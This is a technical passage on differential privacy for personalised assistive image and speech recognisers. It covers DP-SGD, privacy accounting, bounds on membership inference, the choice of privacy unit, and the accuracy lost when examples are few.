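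Adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small extra probability δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The probabilities come only from the random choices that *M* makes. The guarantee holds regardless of where the data came from or what an attacker already knows.

The noisy count meets this condition with δ = 0 if the noise *z* follows a Laplace distribution with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|*z*|). One person changes the true count by at most one, which changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 14 people at ε = 0.1.

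*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the definition without δ and called it "ε-indistinguishability". It treated ε as a matter of policy and showed that some leakage is unavoidable, because if ε is far below 1/*n* for a dataset of *n* records, the output has to look much the same for every possible dataset and is therefore useless. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ to allow for noise that follows a bell curve. Such noise occasionally takes an extreme value at which the ratio of probabilities exceeds e^ε, and δ covers these cases.

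The value of δ matters because it can allow a complete loss of privacy. A procedure that picks one of *n* records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*, although it always exposes somebody. Harvard University's *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2025), a set of lecture slides, therefore recommends a δ far below 1/*n*, ideally around 2⁻⁵⁰, and gives 0.01 to 1 as the usual range for a good ε. The common shortcut of setting δ = 1/*n* looks especially poor for small datasets, since with 40 videos it would allow a 2.5% chance of publishing any given one.

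Differential privacy limits only what follows from a person's own data being in the dataset, so it still permits some inferences that the person might resent. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a study that finds a link between smoking and lung cancer. Anyone who knows that you smoke can then conclude that you are at greater risk, whether or not you took part in the study. Similarly, a differentially private study could establish that a certain tremor in the voice suggests Parkinson's disease, and a listener could then apply this to somebody who never contributed a recording.

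### What happens after training, and after training again

A private output keeps its guarantee under any further processing that doesn't use the original data again, a property called post-processing. If *f* is the later step, then *f*(*M*(*D*)) lands in a set *T* exactly when *M*(*D*) lands in the set of outputs that *f* maps into *T*, and the definition already covers that set. A vendor can therefore compress a private model, copy it to a million phones or use it to answer unlimited queries without weakening the guarantee for the people in its training data. An attack is also a later step, so more computing power or outside knowledge cannot break the guarantee.

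The condition about the original data matters for personalisation. If a phone downloads a shared model trained with differential privacy and fine-tunes it on its owner's photos, the people whose data trained the shared model are still protected, but the owner isn't, because the guarantee doesn't cover the fine-tuning.

Using the same data more than once weakens the guarantee. By simple composition, if *k* procedures are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, publishing all their outputs is (*k*ε, *k*δ)-differentially private. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that this holds even when somebody chooses each procedure after seeing the earlier outputs. If a user adds an object every month and shares a model retrained with ε = 1 each time, the guarantee for the oldest recordings will have weakened to ε = 12 after a year.

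The total often grows more slowly than this, because some outputs make *D* look more likely and others *D*′, and these partly cancel out. Vadhan shows that when ε is small, the total over *k* steps grows roughly in proportion to √*k*, if we accept a slightly larger δ. Private training is feasible only because of this slower growth, since training a model takes many small steps that each use the data.

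### A limit on every membership attack

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker inspects a model and decides whether example *x* was in its training data. Let *T* be the set of models that would make the attacker answer yes. If *x* was in the data, the probability of a yes is the attack's true positive rate. If it was not, the probability of a yes is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

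TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) credits this result to Hall and colleagues. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) traces the underlying idea, treating an attack as a statistical test, to Wasserman and Zhou in 2010. The argument does not depend on how the attack works, so it applies equally to LiRA and to attacks not yet invented.

Applying the definition to the answer "no" gives another limit, which is stricter when ε is large:

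TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε.

At ε = 2 and δ = 0.001, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most about 7.5% of the training examples (7.389 × 1% + 0.1%). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it can identify at most 0.84%. Tobaben and colleagues, who also ran LiRA against classifiers trained with differential privacy, used these settings in part of their ten-shot experiment. They set δ to one divided by the number of training images, which was 1,000. The table compares their results for models with FiLM adapters to the stricter of the two limits.

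| ε | Most the guarantee allows, FPR 1% | Measured, FPR 1% | Most the guarantee allows, FPR 0.1% | Measured, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.37% | 0.22% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 2.6% | 0.84% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8.2% | 99.97% | 1.5% |
| No differential privacy | 100% | 78.8% | 100% | 52.5% |

At ε = 1, the limit is close to what LiRA achieved. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing at these rates, yet LiRA identified only 8.2% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 78.8% when the model had no protection. Models in which only the head was trained gave similar results at each ε.

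The gap has several causes. In their later study of dataset size, Tobaben and colleagues point out that differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every training example except one, while an attacker using LiRA knows only what kind of data the model was trained on. This attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the training set acts as extra noise. The guarantee also has to hold for the most exposed example in the worst possible dataset, whereas the measured rates are averages over ordinary photographs.

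It is a matter of judgement how reassuring the measured column is at ε = 8. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) notes that the theoretical limit is tight, so no better formula would replace it, but argues that ε = 8 can still offer protection. The measurements support this for LiRA, but they can't show that a stronger attack would fail. A developer who chooses ε = 8 is therefore relying mostly on experiments rather than on a proof that covers every person in the data, which ε = 1 would provide.

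If δ is negligible, the limit also means that when an attacker flags an example as a member, the odds that it was in the training data rise by a factor of at most e^ε. If a tenth of all candidates are members, the odds start at 1 to 9. At ε = 2 they can rise to 7.4 to 9, so at most 45% of flagged examples are members. At ε = 8 the ceiling is 99.7%. With the true positive rates that Tobaben and colleagues measured at a false positive rate of 1%, 22% of flagged examples would be members at ε = 2, 48% at ε = 8 and 90% without differential privacy.

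This helps with the dispute over what counts as a realistic threat. Jebreel and colleagues require a serious attack to reach 95% precision. That means raising the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, which is impossible if ε is below about 5.1. By that standard, a guarantee can be worth having even when ε is well above 1.

The odds calculation fails when the false positive rate is near or below δ. At δ = 0.001, the guarantee allows an attack to identify 0.1% of the training images with no false alarms. That is one of the 1,000 images, the same number revealed by the procedure that publishes a random record.

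### One frame, one video, one object or one person

An ε is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of privacy, which is how much the two datasets in the definition differ. Tobaben and colleagues protected individual images, which is called example-level privacy. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, define two datasets as adjacent if one results from adding or removing all of a single user's examples. They argue that this user-level privacy is preferable when each person contributes many recordings.

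A guarantee for one example does extend to a group of examples, but it weakens quickly. To get from a dataset with *k* images of an object to one with none, remove the images one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, so all *k* together can change it by a factor of e^(*k*ε). The δ terms also build up, because each later factor multiplies the earlier ones:

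ε for the group = *k*ε

δ for the group = δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)).

Differential privacy's guarantee for a single image weakens when it is extended to a group of images, a property called group privacy. If an object appears in ten images, each with a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, then ε for the object as a whole is 10 and δ is about 0.13. An attack with a false positive rate of 1% could detect that a single image was in the training data at most 2.7% of the time, but the guarantee would allow it to detect the object's presence almost every time.

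The experiment with ten images per class started from a weaker guarantee, ε = 2 and δ = 0.001. Its group δ is 0.47 for four images and exceeds 1 for five, so there is no guarantee for groups of five or more. Even where the table shows the guarantee limiting the attack to 7.5%, it does not limit an attacker's ability to tell whether a class was in the training data at all. If the images showed someone's insulin pen, the guarantee would make it hard to tell whether a particular photo was used, but not whether the person had taught the app to recognise an insulin pen.

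Video makes the problem worse. At 80 frames per object, as in Find My Things, a user with ten objects would supply 800 frames. The table shows the protection each unit would get if a developer trained a recogniser on such a collection and protected single frames. It omits δ, which would further weaken the guarantee for the larger units.

| Unit | Frames | ε for the unit if each frame has ε = 1 | ε per frame needed for ε = 1 for the unit |
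|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One video | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| One object | 80 | 80 | 0.0125 |
| One person | 800 | 800 | 0.00125 |

Protecting a single frame achieves very little here, because a letter on the table showing the user's address would probably appear in many frames of the same video. A developer who wants to protect whole videos should treat each one as a single example during training and choose the noise to match. This can give a better result than the general formula for groups.

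Repeated words cause the same problem in speech. Liu and Peng (2020), in *Federated Marginal Personalization for ASR Rescoring*, adjusted a speech recogniser using private counts of the words people said, and protected one utterance at a time. They assumed that a sensitive word occurs at most once in an utterance. They acknowledged that user-level protection would be better, since one person may say the same sensitive word several times. For example, a carer's name might appear in dozens of the phrases that a disabled person records.

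The unit matters even more when taking part is itself revealing, as in Project Euphonia, whose contributors made an average of about 600 recordings each. By the group formula, ε = 1 per recording becomes ε = 600 for an average contributor. The per-recording guarantee could hide whether a contributor recorded a particular sentence, but only a user-level guarantee could meaningfully hide whether they were in the collection, and therefore whether they have a speech impairment.

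The guarantee also depends on whether it is defined by adding or removing a unit of data, or by replacing one. The add-or-remove version hides whether an object was in the collection, but an attacker may already know that a user filmed some medicine and want to know which one. Swapping one medicine for another takes a removal and an addition, so converting between the two versions can double the distance between datasets, as Vadhan notes. A guarantee of ε = 1 for an object's presence may therefore be only ε = 2 for its identity.

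### Why a personal model cannot hide its own user

An assistive recogniser trained for one person cannot offer a strong user-level privacy guarantee against anyone who sees the model and still be useful to that person. User-level privacy protects all of a user's data rather than just one frame, which is the protection a user wants. But it requires the model to behave much as it would if it had never seen that user's data, and removing the only user leaves an empty dataset.

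The definition makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy this allows. Suppose a user films ten objects and gives them arbitrary names, such as "Anna's mug" and "spare keys, back door". A model that never saw the user's data may know the ten names, but it can't know which object has which name. Averaged over all the ways of assigning the names, it labels a given object correctly 10% of the time. Now let *T* be the set of models that label this object correctly. The definition gives

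expected accuracy ≤ e^ε × 0.1 + δ.

The limit is about 16% at ε = 0.5, 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. It comes from the guarantee itself, so no training method can do better, however good the backbone.

The limit for a single object is generous, so it doesn't show that ε = 2 or 3 would be a reasonable compromise. A useful recogniser has to know all ten names. Ten names can be assigned to ten objects in 3,628,800 ways, so a model without the user's data has at most a one in 3,628,800 chance of getting them all right. With the user's data, that probability can rise to at most e^ε/3,628,800 + δ. Leaving aside δ, this is less than one in a million at ε = 1 and still only 0.08% at ε = 8. For a model to get all ten right nine times out of ten, ε would have to be at least 15, which allows an attacker's odds to increase more than three-million-fold.

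The names matter because general knowledge doesn't help a model predict them. If a user labels an object "banana", a model trained on public photographs may recognise it without any personal data. In general, if a model without the user's data is right with probability *b*, the two limits on attacks also limit the accuracy of the private personal model, which cannot exceed either e^ε · *b* + δ or 1 − (1 − *b* − δ)/e^ε.

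For speech recognition, *b* could be the share of a user's commands that the general model already understands. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, personalisation could raise that share from 10% to at most 27%, from 40% to at most 78%, or from 71% to at most 89%. A user-level guarantee therefore sets the lowest limit on accuracy for the people whom the general model serves worst. A real training method may fall far short of these limits.

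Vadhan states that differential privacy is not achievable when the purpose of an analysis is to act on one specific individual in the data, such as finding a candidate for a drug trial. Personalisation is a more benign case of this, since its purpose is to make the model depend on one individual.

The conflict arises only if someone other than the user can see the personal model or its answers. Users need no protection from learning about their own keys. If the model never leaves the phone and nobody else can use it, a guarantee has no published output to cover, but it also places no mathematical limit on what a thief who copies the file could infer from it.

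Differential privacy can instead protect single examples within the personal model. The model can then learn that the user owns an insulin pen, because several videos show it, while depending little on anything that appears in only one video. With ten objects and four videos of each, a per-video guarantee could in principle allow a useful model. Leaving aside δ, the group formula turns ε per video into 40ε for the whole collection, so ε per video must be at least 0.38 to reach the 15 needed for naming all ten objects reliably. Even a much larger ε may not be enough, because the noise may still ruin the model. Example-level protection suits accidental details, such as a visitor who walks through one video or a private remark in one recording. It does little for facts that recur throughout the data, including which objects the user owns and how the user's voice sounds.

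The other option is to protect whole users, but only in a part of the model that many people share. This could be a backbone trained on many blind people's videos, or a seed model like the one Tomanek and colleagues trained on disordered speech. No single contributor needs to have much influence on such a model, so noise can hide each person's contribution without hiding what the contributors have in common. In the billboard model, the developer publishes the differentially private shared part to everyone, and each user combines it with their own data on their own device. The contributors get a user-level guarantee, but the personal part has none, so its privacy depends on it staying on the device.

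Hiding everything a person contributes still requires data from many people. Pelikan and colleagues estimate that speech recognition with user-level privacy becomes practical with at least several million users, and even then their guarantee has an ε of 7.2 in one setting and 4.5 in another. Collections of disabled people's data are far smaller. Project Euphonia has about 2,000 speakers and ORBIT has 77 contributors. With so few people, each person contributes a larger share of what the model learns, so hiding that contribution takes more noise relative to what the others contribute.

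## How a model is trained with differential privacy

Differentially private training adds noise at every step. Adding noise only once, to the finished parameters, would require knowing how far one example can move them. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is generally unknown for a neural network, and that enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. One example's effect on a single step is much easier to control. The paper's method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits what each example can contribute to a step, adds noise to hide that contribution, and keeps a running total of the privacy loss.

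### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose there are *n* training examples and the model has parameters θ. Each step changes the parameters to

θ − (η/*qn*) · [ Σᵢ *g*ᵢ / max(1, ‖*g*ᵢ‖/*C*) + *z* ],

where the sum runs over a random batch, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of example *i* and ‖*g*ᵢ‖ its length (or norm), *q* is the chance of an example entering the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The noise *z* has an independent value for every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*.

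Each training step uses a random batch of examples. Each example enters with probability *q*, independently of the others, so the batch size varies. An attacker who sees the result of the step can't be sure that a given example was in the batch. Without this randomness, the same noise would give a much weaker guarantee.

Differentially private training computes a separate gradient for each example. Ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient, which is quicker to compute, but one example can dominate that average. If 99 gradients have length 0.1 and one has length 50, shortening the average still leaves an update that points almost entirely in the direction of the longest gradient. Each gradient must also depend only on its own example. Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, rescales each example using the others in its batch, so one person's recording can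 alter everyone else's gradient. Developers therefore replace it, usually with group normalisation, which normalises each example separately.

Storing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of memory. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduced "ghost clipping", which finds the length of each gradient without storing the gradient. Ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a widely used library for private training, and nearly the same amount as ordinary training.

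The algorithm **clips** each example's gradient by shrinking it to length *C* if it is longer, without changing its direction. Adding or removing one example can then change the sum of the gradients by at most *C*. Without this limit, no finite amount of noise would be enough to guarantee differential privacy.

If *C* is too small, most gradients shrink to the same length, and their sum may point in a different direction from the true one. Raising *C* also increases the noise, whose standard deviation is σ*C*. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients, though measuring that median also uses the private data. Tobaben and colleagues searched values of *C* between 0.2 and 10 for their few-shot classifiers.

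Clipping limits an example's influence but doesn't hide it from someone who knows the rest of the batch, so the training algorithm then adds noise. The noise multiplier, σ, is the size of the noise relative to the most that one example can contribute.

**Update the parameters.** The formula divides by *qn*, the expected batch size, because the actual size might reveal whether somebody's example was in the batch. Every step after the noise is added is post-processing, so the developer can feed the noisy gradient into a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam without further privacy loss.

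These steps also determine the unit of privacy. To protect whole videos, a developer combines the gradients of each video's frames before clipping, so that each video contributes at most *C*.

Omitting a step rarely causes a visible failure. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes a library for private training, warns that a model with a flawed privacy mechanism often trains smoothly and becomes more accurate, which hides the fault.

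### From noise to epsilon

A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε and δ from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. It tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with a given example in the data and its probability without that example. The privacy loss is random because the output depends on the noise added during training.

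The calculation is simplest when every example takes part in every step. As Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, set out, the worst-case loss from one step then follows a bell curve with mean 1/(2σ²) and a variance of twice that. Losses from successive steps add up, so after *T* steps the total *L* has mean *T*/(2σ²) and again a variance of twice the mean. This is exactly the loss from a single step in which one example could contribute √*T* times as much. The accountant then finds

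δ = E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − *L*)) ],

where E denotes the average over the random values of *L*. A loss far above ε counts almost fully towards δ, and one slightly above it counts very little.

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from each step. With probability 1 − *q*, the example is left out and the step's output reveals nothing about it, and the attacker doesn't know when this happens. For small ε, a step that would have a privacy loss of ε if the example were always included has a loss of only about *q*ε.

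Abadi and colleagues give a case with *q* = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, for which their accountant calculates a total ε of 1.26. Each example takes part in 100 steps on average. If the attacker knew which 100 steps, the formula above would give an ε of about 13 for the same noise. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping secret which examples took part in which steps. Much real code instead shuffles the data and works through it in order, and this calculation does not cover that method.

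The choice of accountant, the method used to add up privacy losses, matters nearly as much. For the same case, the best general method available in 2016 gave ε = 9.34, because it did not take the noise distribution into account. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked averages of exponentials of the privacy loss, known as moments. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) restated this method in terms of Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and tightened it. Newer "lossless" accountants track the entire distribution of the loss.

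The choice of accountant changes the stated ε but not the model. Tobaben and colleagues trained classifiers on ten images per class with ε = 8 at δ = 0.001. When they recalculated the guarantee at δ = 0.00001, a Rényi accountant gave an ε of 10.3 to 10.5 and a lossless one gave 9.5 to 9.7. Changing δ affected ε more than changing the accountant did.

In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) improved the formula for Rényi accountants. For batches of a fixed size and a guarantee about replacing one example with another, the Rényi accountant then gave a smaller ε than a lossless accountant in some settings and a larger one in others. It can give a smaller ε because a lossless accountant has to use a worst case that covers every possible value of ε at once, while a Rényi accountant needs one that covers only the particular average it tracks. Both accountants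 give valid upper limits, so a developer can state the smaller.

Research has also improved the sampling. When each example enters each batch independently, some take part more often than others and are more exposed. In Abadi and colleagues' case, examples take part in 100 steps on average, typically give or take about ten. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, had every example take part in the same number of steps, with the steps chosen at random. Across more than 60 realistic configurations, this required up to 9.6% less noise for the same guarantee. The advantage appeared when noise was low and vanished when it was high, so the method would help least when training on a small collection with a strong guarantee.

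### Ten objects, twenty steps

Suppose a developer trains only the head of a recogniser for ten objects, on top of a backbone that produces 768 features. The head has one weight for each pair of feature and object, plus one extra number per object, for a total of 768 × 10 + 10 = 7,690 parameters. The developer sets *C* = 1, uses every example in each of 20 steps, and wants ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001.

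The 20 steps are equivalent to one in which an example can contribute √20, or about 4.47. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the exact condition for Gaussian noise. If Δ is the most that one example can contribute and Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *t*, the guarantee holds if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

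With Δ = √20, the smallest σ that satisfies this is about 16.7. The older textbook formula gives about 21.7. Simple composition, with ε and δ split evenly between the steps, would require a σ of about 72, even with Balle and Wang's exact condition for each step.

The noise at each step has a typical length of σ*C* times the square root of the number of parameters, which is 16.7 × √7,690, or about 1,460. Each clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, so the sum can't be longer than the number of examples, which is 100 with ten shots per object, 1,000 with 100 shots and 10,000 with 1,000 shots. The sum reaches this limit only if all the gradients point the same way. If each object's gradients pointed the same way but were at right angles to those of the other objects, the sum for ten shots would have length 32.

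The noise depends on how much one example could contribute, so it doesn't shrink when there are fewer examples, which is the basic difficulty for personal recognisers. A weaker guarantee of ε = 8 lowers σ to about 2.7 and the length of the noise to about 235, which is still more than twice the largest possible sum with ten shots. A guarantee that also hides which of two videos the user supplied would need twice the noise, since a swap can change the sum by 2*C*.

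The example uses full batches because random sampling would not reduce this noise. Räisä and colleagues showed that over many steps, the required σ becomes proportional to *q*. The update divides the noise by *q*, so the two effects cancel. A smaller batch therefore has the same effective noise, plus extra variation from the choice of examples. Sampling is useful when a dataset is too large to process at every step, but a few hundred examples can all be processed each time.

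### Why the length of the noise is misleading

At ten shots, the noise does less harm than its length of 1,460 suggests, even though the signal's length is at most 100. The noise spreads evenly over 7,690 dimensions, so its standard deviation in any single direction is only 16.7, while the useful signal is concentrated in a few dimensions.

With ten shots, one object's examples can contribute at most 10 per step in the direction they push the head. If they keep pushing the same way for 20 steps, their contributions can add up to 200. The noise at each step is independent and partly cancels out, so it grows only by a factor of √20, to about 75. The table compares the two ways of measuring the problem.

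| Shots per object | Largest possible sum of gradients in one step | Length of noise in one step | Largest push for one object over 20 steps | Noise in that direction over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 1,460 | 80 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,460 | 200 | 75 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,460 | 2,000 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,460 | 20,000 | 75 |

The second comparison is closer to what determines accuracy. To recognise a new picture, the head multiplies the picture's features by each object's weights and adds up the results. Noise in the weights changes this score only along the direction of the picture's features, so noise in the other 767 directions has no effect. By this comparison, a hundred shots look like more than enough, but the four videos per object that Find My Things collects look marginal at best. Real gradients would not reach the upper limit of 80, because they point in different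 directions and shrink as the model learns.

In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, and the points for different classes lie far apart. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a backbone arranges the new classes in nearly this way, the error of a head trained with noisy gradients does not depend on the number of features, *p*. "Nearly" means that no feature differs from its ideal value by more than about 1/√*p*.

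For 768 features that limit is about 0.036. Wang and colleagues measured a median deviation of about 0.10 for a vision transformer on ordinary photographs and 0.20 for an older convolutional backbone. The theorem therefore helps explain why good backbones suit private training, but it doesn't guarantee that the number of features won't affect a given recogniser. Wang and colleagues also found private training less robust than ordinary training when something disturbs the features. Blurring or bad framing might disturb them, and blind users can't easily check their pictures for either.

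One remedy is to use principal component analysis to reduce the features to the few directions in which they vary most. Wang and colleagues found that this restored much of the accuracy lost to disturbed features. If the directions are calculated from the private data, they can also reveal information about it, so Abadi and colleagues added noise to that calculation too.

Something similar seems to happen in larger models. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) reports that a few principal components account for most of the gradient when language models are fine-tuned privately. Most of the noise then falls in directions that training hardly uses.

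### What to train

The total length of the noise depends on how many parameters the developer trains, although the noise multiplier doesn't. This table extends the example to a vision transformer with 85.8 million parameters. The LoRA figures are for rank 8 on two 768-by-768 matrices in each of 12 layers.

| What is trained | Parameters | Length of noise in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 7,690 | 1,460 |
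| Head and FiLM adapters | 46,090 | 3,600 |
| Head and LoRA adapters | about 303,000 | 9,200 |
| Everything | about 85.8 million | 155,000 |

The gradient for a head is (*p* − *y*)*f*ᵀ, where *p* is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the objects, *y* is a list with a 1 for the correct object and 0 for the rest, and *f* is the list of features with an extra 1 at the end. Its length is ‖*p* − *y*‖ · ‖*f*‖. At the start, when every object has a probability of 10%, the error ‖*p* − *y*‖ is about 0.95. If the features have length 20, the gradient has length 19, and clipping to *C* = 1 removes almost all of it. Later, examples the model has learned produce gradients too small to be clipped, while clipping still shortens the gradients of examples it gets wrong. Clipping therefore limits the influence of unusual examples the most. These tend to be the easiest to detect by membership inference,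 but they may also be the ones a disabled user most needs the model to learn.

FiLM adapters add few parameters. Tobaben and colleagues trained 38,400 adapter parameters in the vision transformer and 11,648 in a convolutional backbone. Clipping applies to the combined gradient of the head and adapters, so a large gradient in the head also reduces the adapters' gradients, while the noise added to each adapter's gradient stays the same.

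LoRA's update is the product *BA* of two thin matrices, and developers usually start *B* at zero and *A* at random values. While *B* is zero, changing *A* has no effect on the output, so the gradient for *A* is zero and the first update to *A* is entirely the noise added for privacy. Later, both matrices contain noise, and the model multiplies them together.

The starting values therefore matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models*, adapted a speech recogniser with 600 million parameters at ε = 10. As they increased the spread of the starting values in *A*, word error rate first fell and then rose. The best setting gave 11.0% on the harder of two test sets. Freezing *A* and training only *B* halved the number of trained parameters and gave 11.3%. LoRA also worked better in the feed-forward layers than in the attention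 layers, where developers more often put it.

The best method at an equal number of steps trained only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, which made up 0.4% of the parameters. Training every bias term made the model diverge, so Liu and colleagues froze those in the normalisation layers. Training fewer parameters uses less memory, so a developer can use larger batches. With batches four times as large, the bias-only method took about as much computing time as full private fine-tuning, and its error on the harder test set fell from 10.9% to 9.1%.

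Researchers disagree about how much the number of trained parameters itself matters. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* argues that training fewer is not necessarily better. Tobaben and colleagues found that the number had little effect in many of their experiments, but full fine-tuning did worst under differential privacy in their tests with 1,000 images per task. Noise in a direction that the new task doesn't use can still damage what the backbone has already learned. Training only a head or a small adapter leaves most of the backbone intact, so it is the safer choice when there are few examples.

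### Clipping each layer separately

Large speech models have a further problem, because gradients can be far longer in some layers than in others. For example, if a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 10 and 0.1, and *C* = 1, clipping them together divides both by about ten, leaving 1 and 0.01. The second layer's gradient is then so small that the added noise almost hides it.

Per-layer clipping gives each layer *h* its own limit *C*ₕ. The limits have to satisfy

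*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*_H² = *C*²,

where *H* is the number of layers, so that the whole gradient is still no longer than *C* and the noise does not have to change. With two equal limits of 0.71, the gradients in the example become 0.71 and 0.1. The second layer's signal is ten times as strong as before for the same noise and the same guarantee. The disadvantage is that the layers shrink by different amounts, which changes the direction of the update.

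Abadi and colleagues allowed a separate clipping limit for each layer in 2016, but later work on smaller language models found little benefit. Pelikan and colleagues returned to the idea for a speech transformer with 250 million parameters, in which gradients were very uneven. They tried equal limits, *C*ₕ = *C*/√*H*, and limits that grow with the size of the layer. Their system clips each user's whole update instead of single examples, but the arithmetic is the same. They combined per-layer clipping with LAMB, an optimiser that adjusts each layer's step size to the size of its weights. Per-layer clipping helped more when the noise was stronger, and made much less difference in ordinary centralised training.

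### Letting the data choose the parameters

Adapters restrict the form of an update, while a newer group of methods restricts which parameters the update changes. But choosing the most useful parameters means looking at the private data, which uses up some of the privacy budget.

*SPARTA* (Makni, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a vision model's weights into groups, adds up the absolute values of the noisy gradients in each group, and trains only the groups with the highest totals. Selecting the groups uses as much of the privacy budget as one extra pass through the data. In the ten-object example, one pass is one step, so σ would rise only from 16.7 to about 17.1. On several image tasks, training only the selected groups gave better accuracy than private training of the whole model, the last layer, or the first and last layers.

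A large gradient is an imperfect guide to which layers to train, however, because a layer can be useful to train and still be easily damaged by noise. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language models. The method first generates artificial text with differential privacy. Any later use of that text is post-processing, so many choices of layers can be compared on it without further privacy loss. The method briefly trains each candidate set of layers with clipping and with the most harmful disturbance of the same size as the expected noise, then keeps the set that performs best. For a model with 350 million parameters at ε = 5, average accuracy on four language tasks rose from 65.0% to 67.3%.

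Neither method works well on a single user's collection. A ranking based on a few dozen noisy gradients would be largely random, and a few dozen videos are too few to produce good artificial ones under a strict privacy guarantee. A vendor with recordings from many people could use such a method to decide once which parts of a recogniser every user's phone should train.

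## What differential privacy costs in accuracy when examples are few

The noise in private training does not shrink when there are fewer examples, so models trained on small datasets lose the most accuracy. Tobaben and colleagues measured this loss for image classifiers in 2023. They used two backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large public collection of labelled photographs. One was a convolutional network with 23.5 million parameters and the other a vision transformer with 85.8 million. They adapted each backbone to new tasks using 1 to 500 training images per class, both without differential privacy and with it at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The privacy guarantee applied to each image individually.

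They varied the number of shots on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain everyday photographs, and on SVHN, where the model has to read a digit from a house number photographed from the street. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the transformer with FiLM adapters. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1% on CIFAR-100.

| Task | Shots per class | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
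|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23.8% | 71.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.6% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 96.9% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.1% | 53.3% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71.6% | 88.1% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 89.4% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | 10 | 11.1% | 14.4% | 31.0% |
| SVHN | 100 | 17.0% | 53.4% | 87.7% |
| SVHN | 500 | 43.7% | 83.7% | 93.6% |

With ten shots or fewer, accuracy under differential privacy was poor. With 100 shots, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly as high as without privacy, and a model in which only the head was trained exceeded 90% at ε = 1. Accuracy on SVHN was still only 23.5% with 100 shots and ε = 2. The CIFAR-10 results fit the earlier calculation for ten objects, in which the noise nearly equalled the most that four videos could contribute but was small compared with the contribution of a hundred. At five shots, the closest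 setting to four videos, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 15% at ε = 1 and 51% at ε = 8, against 92% without privacy.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training images, which for ten shots of CIFAR-10 is 0.01, a very loose value. They also left the search for training settings out of the privacy calculation, a common practice.

At low ε, the private models did about equally badly on their training pictures and on new ones. An ordinary model trained on few examples learns its training pictures almost perfectly and does worse on new ones. An app using such a private model might fail to recognise a user's mug even in the video used to train it.

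### The cost in recordings

Tobaben and colleagues also found that a private model needs about 4 to 8 times as many examples at ε = 8 to match an ordinary model trained on five or ten shots. At ε = 1, it needs about 20 times as many if only the head is trained and about 35 times as many if every parameter is trained.

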